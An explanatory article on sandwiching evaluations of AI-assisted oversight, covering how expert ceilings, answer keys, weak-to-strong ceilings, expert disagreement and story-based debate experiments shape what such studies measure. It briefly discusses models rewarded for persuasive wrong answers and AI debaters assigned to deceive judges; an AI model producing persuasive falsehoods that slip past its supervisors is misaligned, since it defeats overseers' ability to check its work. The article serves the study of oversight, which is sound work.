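# Expert ceilings and ground truth in sandwiching evaluations of AI-assisted oversight

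## How a sandwiching evaluation is built

A sandwiching evaluation is an AI safety experiment that tests whether non-experts in a subject, helped by an AI model they cannot fully trust, can reach the answers that experts would give. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups, more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. Researchers use the design to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.

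Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that get high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, their ratings reward persuasiveness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the mistakes that survive training are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about AI agents that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically wrong in some ways.

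Oversight of a model that knows more than everyone is hard to study directly, because nobody could tell whether the supervisors had done well. An evaluation needs a correct answer, known to some person or kept in some record, that the supervisors cannot see. Sandwiching therefore uses supervisors who know less than the model, and experts who know more than the model grade the outcome.

Interest in testing people predates the term "sandwiching". In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments could settle how human reasoning, emotion and bias affect the training of AI systems. The oversight methods are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier AI developer using such a method in production.

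### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. Her running example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which she suspected had learned enough from medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had been trained only to continue text as some internet user might, so it did not reliably give that advice. Someone with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 had no obvious way to elicit the advice, or to tell whether an answer was the best the model could give.

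One of Cotra's suggested projects concerns programming. Expert software engineers first provide demonstrations and feedback, which the researchers use to fine-tune a coding model (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. The researchers then look for a process that people who cannot code could use, without the engineers' help, to produce an equally good training signal. They test this by checking whether the resulting model performs as well as the one the engineers trained. She suggested similar projects on long answers to economics or physics questions, and on translation by people who barely know one of the two languages.

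The researchers can give the non-programmers a good deal of help. Other models might explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers. The researchers might also split a problem among many people, ask the model to justify its choices in simpler words, or train the non-programmers and filter out their less reliable judgements.

The experts' knowledge must not enter any of these tools. If an engineer writes a checklist that the non-programmers use to review each function, a good result may show little more than that engineers write useful checklists. Cotra hoped that a method that worked across several subjects, and for people at several skill levels, would keep working after models overtook the best humans. That hope is reasonable only if the method never relied on someone who knew more than the model. The method can still use knowledge that the model learned from expert writing, because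 the task is to get that knowledge out of the model.

A company that simply wanted a good coding model would hire the engineers and keep them. Sandwiching makes the job harder on purpose.

### Roles and loops

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal, which they describe as untested at that point, into a more definite protocol. Most of them worked at the AI developer Anthropic. They assign three roles:

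- The expert evaluators have all the skills and knowledge needed to oversee the task, and they make a good-faith effort to do so. The protocol treats their evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. They take part only at the end of each cycle, and the non-experts may not use any help from them before that, including anything they wrote earlier.
- The model has most or all of the skills the task requires, but nobody expects it to apply them reliably. Under straightforward testing it does significantly worse than the experts.
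- The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well. They lack some crucial skill or piece of knowledge, so without help they can neither do the task reliably nor check the model's attempt. They have to get the task done and also build justified confidence that they have done so.

The description of the model distinguishes capability from alignment. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. A model that is capable in this sense but still does badly when simply asked the question is misaligned on that task. The experiment is about this kind of failure, because supervision can't draw out knowledge the model doesn't have.

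Whether somebody counts as a non-expert also depends on the model. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant. Two of them beat the model's best result without the assistant, so the researchers left both out of the results. This kept the participants' unaided performance below the model's, as sandwiching requires, but the researchers acknowledge that it also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help does nothing for a participant.

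A full programme of experiments runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to align the model and stop when they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method, run the inner loop again, and eventually decide whether any method of that type is good enough. If none is, they also want to know how often the method fails and how much harm its failures would do.

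The aim is a method that people in the inner loop can use correctly at the first attempt, without correction, because supervisors of a model that outperforms every expert would have no outer loop. The experiment therefore also tests how participants decide when to stop. In the 2022 trial, however, Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question to encourage them to explore different strategies. They acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties, because participants no longer had to work out for themselves when a strategy had become reliable. The assisted participants did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided, but remained below the published estimates for experts.

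### Two relaxations

That trial also simplified Cotra's design in two deliberate ways.

Bowman and colleagues used what they call a static model. Participants tried to get correct answers by talking to the model, but they could not retrain it or inspect its internal workings. This excludes many possible oversight methods. The researchers argue that this limit matters little when participants succeed, since a team that reliably gets good answers from a fixed model has already solved a useful version of the problem, and its answers could later serve as training data.

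Their other relaxation replaces experts with labels. The researchers choose a task with an existing test set, such as multiple-choice questions, and score the participants against the labels in its answer key, so no expert has to be present. This is cheap and quick, which probably explains much of the appeal of the simplified design.

An evaluation that replaces the experts with an answer key no longer measures the best attainable result. In the original design, the experts supervise the same model with the same care, and their result shows how much good supervision can get out of it. If assisted participants score 80% against a key, the missing 20 points may reflect poor oversight, or they may be beyond what this model could have achieved under anyone's supervision. Bowman and colleagues accept that they can measure less precisely how satisfactory a method is, but they maintain that incremental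 improvement against the labels still counts as progress.

Another drawback of multiple-choice questions is that they aren't the kind of task Cotra wanted. She wanted what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, where nobody can write down a simple rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Multiple-choice questions each have one correct option, so an answer key is enough to grade them. Advice that nobody has labelled in advance can't be graded that way, but experts can still judge it.

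### Choosing a task

Discussion of Cotra's proposal among alignment researchers produced four criteria for a good sandwiching project, most of them about the choice of task.

A sandwiching project needs an aligned metric, which is a way to tell whether the method worked, based on experts or another source of correct answers. It also needs a model that can do better than the labelers, the people whose judgements will train it. One way to check this is to train a model directly on the aligned metric and see how well it does, though this is expensive.

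It also needs headroom, which means that ordinary training on the labelers' feedback should leave plenty of room for improvement. The shortfall should come mainly from a poor training objective, because researchers learn little about oversight from a model that does badly because it is too weak. In the weaker version of this criterion, a larger model improves the result, but a better objective would improve it a lot at the same size. In the stronger version, which would more closely resemble the feared future situation, larger models bring no improvement, or stay far below the best possible result however large they become.

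The last criterion is a natural plan of attack, meaning some fairly simple approach that the researchers expect to work.

The worked example was question answering on long documents. The model reads a document that nearly fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), while each labeler sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The questions should require putting together information from several parts of the text. The proposal graded itself as follows:

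| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | 5/5 | People who read the whole document can decide whether an answer is right |
| Model better than the labelers | 3/5 | The advantage comes from a somewhat artificial limit on what labelers see, and models of the time might fail on the interesting questions |
| Headroom | 2/5 | Simple baselines might be hard to beat, and a larger model would be one of the best ways to improve |
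| Plan of attack | 4/5 | Several approaches looked reasonable |

The suggested plan used three trained models: one to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, another to search the document for the quotation most likely to convince that judge, and a third to pick the answer most likely to have good support. An obvious weakness, noted in the proposal, is that a quotation can mislead when taken out of context.

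These grades reflect what models could do around 2021, and the two middle ones especially would need to be redone for any current model. They still show that restricting what labelers can read gives an almost perfect source of correct answers, but only by making the labelers' ignorance artificial. Bowkis and colleagues instead recommend using real differences in expertise, with tasks that are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for a non-expert. The expert's evaluation then serves as the ground truth, the correct answer for testing different oversight methods.

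### Four scores on one line

A complete experiment produces four accuracy figures. The unassisted score is the accuracy of the non-experts without the model. The model-alone score is the accuracy of the model when researchers ask it directly, and it is also what a person would get by accepting every answer the model gives. The assisted score is the accuracy of the non-experts when they work with the model. The expert score comes from the experts, and an experiment that treats it as the best attainable result uses it as an expert ceiling. With invented numbers:

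| Unassisted | Model-alone | Assisted | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 78% | 92% |

The scores may not come out in this order. The assisted score can fall below the model-alone score if people overrule the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

A relative standard tests whether one oversight method beats another method or an unassisted baseline. Here the assisted non-experts gain 28 points over their unassisted score, but they would gain 20 of those points by copying the model's answers, so their gain over the model alone is 8 points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, a follow-up to the 2022 trial, stress that researchers should test whether a protocol outperforms simple deference to the model. The simple protocols in their two studies showed no overall advantage.

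An absolute standard tests whether oversight reaches a fixed level of correctness, regardless of how other methods score. If the work requires 90%, a score of 78% fails, however large the gain. Participants could also meet the requirement without contributing anything, by copying a model that scored 93% alone. Researchers often use the expert score to help choose the level. If they have labels instead of experts, they can still set a level, but they have less reason to choose one number over another.

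Much recent work uses relative standards. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares protocols by how strongly each favours an AI that tells the truth over one that deceives. Such a comparison can rank one protocol above another without showing that either is safe to rely on.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models and labels from high-quality human raters as the answer key. Ordinary raters working alone averaged 75.1% accuracy, or 80.6% by majority vote, and an AI rater scored 87.7%. When the AI rater decided the cases it was confident about and left the others to people, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also saw evidence from the AI's searches. The combination therefore met the researchers'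 standard of beating both people and AI working alone, though at 91.3% it still misjudged about 167 sentences.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply what they call the "sandwich" protocol to a task similar to Cotra's programming example. People without software expertise tell a coding model what website they want. The system breaks the request into a tree of small questions, which users answer by selecting or ranking options, and then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the intended requirements that the document satisfies. In the main test, a language model played the non-expert and another judged the result. A smaller trial used one hired person on ten cases.

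With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the documents, the system scored 0.554 against 0.359 for free-form chat, a 54% improvement that is the paper's headline result. But the improvement is only 19% over Google's coding tool, which scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. A score of 0.554 also means that the document missed nearly half of the requirements. Zhou and colleagues describe the documents as expert-level, yet their main results include no score for documents produced under expert supervision.

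## What the expert score measures

To claim that non-experts reached expert level, researchers need an expert score for comparison. They take that score from one of four sources, but use similar names for all of them, such as "expert", "ceiling" and "upper bound". The sources differ in whether a higher score is possible and what it would mean.

| Source of the expert score | Can a score exceed it? | What a higher score would mean |
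|---|---|---|
| Experts answer the questions, and researchers mark them against an answer key | Yes | Closer agreement with the key than those particular experts reached |
| Experts judge the answers, and their verdicts serve as the key | No, the ceiling is 100% by construction | Nothing, because any answer that departs from the verdict counts as wrong, even a better one |
| People answer the questions without a restriction, such as a time limit, that the participants face | Yes | The model helped more than removing the restriction would have |
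| Researchers train a model on the true labels and test it | Yes | Training on the labels had not brought out everything the model could do |

In their 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues reported two expert scores, one from people who worked without a time limit and one that was a guess rather than a measurement.

### Two expert figures from other tests

The trial used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions, many from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests how well people understand stories of about 5,000 words. A story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five so that participants had to rely on the model to find what they needed. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

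Five people worked on each task, and the researchers kept the results of four. Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. Because the assisted questions came first, any benefit from practice would have raised the unassisted score.

Participants could use the assistant however they liked. On MMLU, they came to trust its facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restart the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations, which they could look up in the story.

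| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, average individual | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unassisted, pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted, average individual | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted, pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The expert score of 90.0 for MMLU comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark and hypothesised that a committee of experts would score about that much. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to ask people to answer MMLU questions, so they had no measured expert score to use.

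The 93.5 for QuALITY does come from real people. Pang and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, recorded it for a team of readers with no time limit. They needed no special expertise, since any fluent English speaker with a college education should be able to answer the questions. The readers' advantage over the participants was that they could finish the story. Debate experiments that hide a passage from the judge give a similar advantage to whoever has read it.

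Neither expert figure comes from the 100 questions that the assisted participants answered. A participant with the assistant could in principle beat 93.5% on QuALITY if the assistant's answers included details that careful readers overlook. That would show that five minutes with the model led to more correct answers than a full reading, but it wouldn't measure expertise in any wider sense.

Both expert figures are for groups, a committee and a team, so the pooled scores are the fairer comparison. To pool the answers, the researchers treated each participant's stated confidence as a probability, multiplied the probabilities for each option across the four participants, and chose the option with the highest product. On QuALITY, pooling reduced the gap to the expert figure from 16.7 points to 7.5. But with only 100 questions, the pooled score has a margin of error of about seven points either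 way.

On MMLU, pooling four people's answers added 8.8 points to the unassisted score but only 2.6 to the assisted one, possibly because people using the same assistant tended to accept the same mistakes. On QuALITY, where they could check the assistant's claims against the story, pooling added 9.2 points to the assisted score.

### The people left out, and other limits

The researchers excluded two participants who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on timed QuALITY without any help. Both scores are higher than the pooled score of the four people who had the assistant. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

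These two people were the closest the trial had to experts taking the same kind of test under the same conditions. The fast reader, working alone with five minutes per story, scored within 4.5 points of a team that had no time limit. If the researchers had kept both people, the average unassisted scores would have been about 62.6% and 56.7%, still below the model's best results. The groups as a whole would therefore have satisfied the sandwiching design, even though these two did not.

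Seeing the correct answer after each question seems to have taught participants little about the subjects. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first, but the average gain was only 0.7%.

Their confidence suggests that, without those answers, they would have been poor judges of when to trust their method. With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions, and 12% of those answers were wrong. A supervisor would have the least reason to recheck these maximum-confidence answers.

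Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. They added that a conversation reveals only what the model outputs when asked, and that other methods could reveal further knowledge it may have. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model's training data probably included many of them, while oversight will matter most on tasks less like a model's training.

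### Experts who sat the test

A year later, in 2023, Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, published GPQA with a measured expert score. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access, highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

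This leaves a gap of 31 points that a model could help non-experts close. The expert ceiling is low, however, so a non-expert who closed the whole gap would still get about a third of the questions wrong.

Two sources describe the second expert figure, 74%, differently. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex describes it as the score after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect, while *Sanity Checks* describes it as the score after discounting questions that the experts later found flawed. If the experts made mistakes, 74% estimates what they could score with more care. If the questions were flawed, the experts lost some points because of errors in the answer key. Either way, a fair comparison would make the same allowance for the assisted non-experts.

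The expert score is harder to establish for Diamond, the best-known subset of GPQA, which has 198 questions. LabIndex gives 81.3%, while the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7%. Any such figure is hard to interpret because of how the questions were selected. According to *Sanity Checks*, Diamond keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. If that rule were applied exactly, the validators would score 100% on Diamond. A new group of experts would do worse, and new non-experts would probably do somewhat better than the original ones, some of whom were unlucky. The original scores therefore exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts.

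Later filtering causes a similar problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws questions from GPQA and two other benchmarks and keeps 620 cases on which its experts, which are AI models, naturally disagreed. The human score of 65% on the full GPQA benchmark does not apply to questions selected this way.

Expert scores on current benchmarks still depend heavily on who the experts are. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry questions based on research papers, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. One of them scored 94.1% on questions in his own specialty. A team testing whether assisted non-experts match "a chemist" would set a very different target depending on which of these scores it used.

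The chemists also mostly made different mistakes from one another. On 414 of the questions, two or three of the eight chose a wrong answer, and 77.5% of the time they chose different wrong answers. The other five or six chemists were right, so a majority vote would have got all 414 correct. As in the 2022 trial, the group's ceiling differs from that of its average member. *ChemExplain* also warns against comparing the chemists' scores directly with its main results for AI models, because the models answered the full benchmark.

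*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature first. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget and the same AI coding assistant. The best attempt is a more demanding target than the average one, but it depends on how many experts try the task, because another expert could raise the baseline but not lower it.

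AI systems can beat this type of ceiling, but it is harder to say what that proves. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the leading models at about 95%, above both of the expert figures for that subset. By 2023, language models had already passed the human baselines on several older benchmarks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined those comparisons and found faults in the data, measures and methods, some of which favoured the systems over people. It concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and no proper evidence that humans were still better. The models of 2023 are out of date, but the objection was to the human baselines, so it applies to any baseline with the same faults.

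### A model trained on the true labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) removed people from the experiment. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the true labels. They call this copy's accuracy the strong ceiling, and say it should intuitively correspond to everything the strong model knows.

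This is close to what Cotra wanted from the experts, which was to show how well the same model could do under their supervision. It also avoids a weakness of the 2022 trial, because the student and the ceiling model take the same test.

Burns and colleagues measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

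Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy and "weak-to-strong" is the student's. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points available, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the true labels.

Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4 on a range of language tasks, and typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. Training without that term usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

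A student can score above the strong ceiling, giving a PGR above 1. This would mean that the ceiling model's score understated its capability, perhaps because fine-tuning elicited it poorly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves PGR blank where the supervisor outperformed the ceiling model, because the formula is then meaningless. PGR can also be negative, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corrupted image.

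A high PGR does not show that a model is accurate enough to use. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, one ceiling model scored only 7.4% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, so a student that recovered the entire gap would still get more than nine in ten problems wrong.

For the assisted participants in the 2022 trial, the same ratio uses their unassisted score as the lower end. On QuALITY, the average individual recovered 63% of the gap to the expert figure, and the pooled group recovered 83%. On MMLU, the pooled group recovered 50%. The MMLU result depends on a guess that the hypothetical committee would score 90%. If the guess had been 85%, the same answers would give 63%.

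The strong ceiling requires true labels, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have these for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. They also show how easily the labels can leak into a method. The student often did best partway through training, then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. Using the true labels to choose when to stop raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. They call this cheating because a real supervisor wouldn't have those labels.

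In their experiment on chatbot replies, the "true" labels were human preferences. The ceiling model was trained to match those preferences, and its score measures how well it did so.

### When experts define the right answer

Medical consultations and business advice may have no answer key, so an expert's opinion is usually used instead. Within the experiment, that opinion counts as correct. If a model recommends a correct treatment that the graders don't recognize and they reject it, the model is marked wrong, so a model that became better than its graders could appear to be getting worse.

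In Zhou and colleagues' study of website requirements, the expert evaluates the result but never performs the task. They describe this as giving an approximate upper bound on what correct supervision could achieve. The effect of an oversight method should then appear as the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

But the experiment measured only one side of this gap, because it had no score from an expert supervising the same model. A language model wrote the target documents from information about real websites. The best result, with GPT-5, was 0.670, and the only upper bound on that scale is the maximum score of 1. An expert supervising GPT-5 might have reached 0.7, which would make the method look nearly as good as expert supervision, or 0.95, which would make it look much worse.

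When several experts vote on the key, no individual expert can expect to score 100%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out what to expect instead. Suppose that three of five doctors see a disease on an X-ray and two do not. The key records the majority view. If another doctor with similar training is equally likely to side with either camp in those proportions, that doctor matches the key with a probability of 0.6. For cases with agreement rate *p*, an expert's expected accuracy is simply *p*. For a mixture of cases it is the average agreement rate:

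expected accuracy = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where each *n* is the number of cases with that rate. If a panel is unanimous on 50 cases and splits three to two on another 50, a typical expert should score 80%.

An expert is very unlikely to score far above this by luck. On 100 cases that all have an agreement rate of 0.6, the probability that an expert scores 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. At a rate of 0.9, it is 99%.

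Elangovan and colleagues checked the model on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists provided the reference answers, and three others answered the same questions. The three averaged about 95% accuracy where the five agreed, but 63% where the five split three to two. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would score 50%.

This can make an AI system look like an expert. When judging whether an X-ray showed a medical device, the radiologists' F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, fell from 0.98 on the clear cases to 0.72 on the disputed ones. Four AI models scored about 0.76 on both. They were far behind the radiologists on the clear cases and slightly ahead on the disputed ones, because the radiologists' score had fallen. Someone who always guessed the panel's majority view correctly would score 100% and beat every radiologist, but would have shown only an ability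 to predict the panel.

Experts also disagreed in another medical study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which ten physicians judged whether answers from language models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, so if one physician's verdicts were the answer key, the others would average about 84%.

The choice of expert mattered even more in *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark that labels how well the evidence supports a cancer treatment recommendation. One oncologist agreed with the benchmark's labels on all 50 cases, and a second agreed on 34. Most of the second oncologist's disagreements fell in a few categories, and this oncologist chose "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases the benchmark labelled that way. The researchers suggest that the two may have differed in how strictly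 they applied the definitions, as well as in clinical judgement. The first oncologist's perfect score shows that an expert can apply the benchmark's definitions consistently, but not that the definitions lead to good medicine.

The most ambiguous cases may not support a ceiling. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which concerns how urgently a patient needs care, a physician reviewed 20 cases chosen for maximum ambiguity and agreed with the expert panel's median answer on six and with GPT-5.4's answer on ten. A sample of one physician and 20 cases is too small to be evidence that the model judged better than the panel, but it shows that an expert could fail most of a test made up of such cases and scored against the panel's answers.

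*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for turning expert disagreement into a single label. The researchers work with Forum AI, which builds automated judges of AI output, and their first application is news. Experts rate answers against written standards, and a senior expert decides when they disagree. If the disagreement seems to reflect reasonable differences of view, a larger group decides instead, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus. The researchers then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the labels about as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

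The experts' agreement on whether answers were neutral was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automated judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 against their consensus. Because that consensus is the standard, the judge cannot get credit for noticing something the experts missed. Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a senior expert's ruling on a disputed label as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

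### Whether approval can count as correctness

Experts, like other people, can approve of a wrong answer. Sandwiching relies on them to catch the non-experts' mistakes, but no one in the experiment checks for mistakes the experts miss. If a confident tone sways both groups, a wrong answer that persuades the non-experts will also persuade the experts grading it, and it will be counted as a success.

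How much this matters depends on how the experts learned their subject. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy where a field has regular patterns and people have had long practice with feedback, and Tetlock, who found that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction. They think medical diagnosis and the evaluation of sensitive content can both meet these conditions. That is easier to accept for diagnosis, where the course of the illness often shows who was right, than for judging whether a news summary was neutral, where the feedback is mostly other people's opinions.

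Questions of value raise a different problem because people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it, a method that moves a model from one view to the other has not made the model more accurate. One reply to this objection, in the discussion of Cotra's proposal, was that disputed moral questions are a small part of what an AI system needs to get right, and that most human values are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them. Jain and colleagues expect trustworthy expert labels to become harder to collect in general as AI improves, and they say moral reasoning may already lack a good way to get them.

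The same Google DeepMind researchers nevertheless write that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI in judging human preferences. The claim led to a dispute in the comments on a blog post in which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work.

A commenter, addressed as Charlie, objected that the assumption is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones. People behave in ways that would be paradoxical if they were always accurate. They give different answers in different contexts, may disagree with their own answer when asked about it, and may even prefer the result of a nonhuman process.

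Sophie Bridgers replied for the researchers that people can be wrong about what they value, particularly under time pressure or with poor incentives. Their claim was about what makes something a human value. If no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and that it would have been better to call humans the source of information about their values. That information could come from careful deliberation, with AI helping people notice biases and contradictions.

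Charlie thought that trying to make people more accurate was the wrong plan. Snap judgements may be an important part of being human, and people's considered conclusions still shift with what they read or how someone frames an argument. An AI system should learn a notion of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. It could also predict what a committee of humans would say about a proposal. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet, and nobody could manipulate it.

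Bridgers and colleagues argued that checking the prediction's accuracy would require some form of human input. They also argued that the checks would have to continue, because values change and the system might behave differently once in use.

On this point they have the better argument, at least for evaluation. To test predictions of what the committee would say, someone has to convene it some of the time and compare. Its verdicts are then the answer key, so the ceiling is 100% by construction. But Charlie's doubts also apply to that key. If people's answers change with the framing of the question, a second committee, or the same one a month later, would not score 100% against the first. A predictor might even match the first committee more often than the second committee does. Suppose any such committee has an 80% chance of approving a proposal. Two independent committees would then agree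 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a predictor that always forecast approval would be right 80% of the time without judging the proposal any better.

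## Gaps made by withholding text or time

Researchers can avoid disputes about who counts as an expert by letting only one of two people read a story. That person is then the expert on the story, whatever either of them knew beforehand. This creates an access gap, a difference in what the two can see. A chemist and a novelist have a skill gap, a difference in what they know or can work out, which remains when both read the same page.

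Much of the human evidence on AI-assisted oversight comes from access gaps. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a long text that the judge (the non-expert participant) has not read, and a question about it with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.
2. They give the whole text to the model, or to a person who plays its part.
3. The judge sees only the question, the two answers, the model's arguments and any passages it quotes. Software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the text.
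4. The judge chooses an answer, and the researchers mark it against the answer key.
5. People who can read the whole text supply the ceiling.

In a milder version, the judge can open the text but has too little time to read it, as in Bowman and colleagues' timed trial.

Access gaps are easy to recreate, however strong the model becomes. Someone who hasn't read a story doesn't know what happens in it, and anyone can become the expert by spending half an hour reading it. By contrast, once a model knows more chemistry than any chemist, nobody can supply an expert ceiling in chemistry.

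Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the set of story questions used in the 2022 trial. Contributors who had read the whole text wrote the questions (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of them, so skimming is not enough.

### Debates about stories

The oversight method in these experiments is usually debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to expose a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

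Two early tests with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue for a right or wrong answer and choose up to three short supporting excerpts. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The workers did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the excerpts. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

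The writers in that experiment had not responded to each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the remaining cases they chose wrongly or declined to answer.

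*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld the story from the judge entirely. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters, and the human debaters stood in for future AI systems. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation. Judges were 84% accurate over 154 debates and 74% accurate over 96 sessions with a single human adviser.

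Judges could ask for more rounds, at a cost. Their score for each session was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who declared 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 with a single human adviser. By this measure, which penalises both length and misplaced confidence, they would have done better not to consult the adviser at all.

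When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges. Judges with a GPT-4 adviser were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

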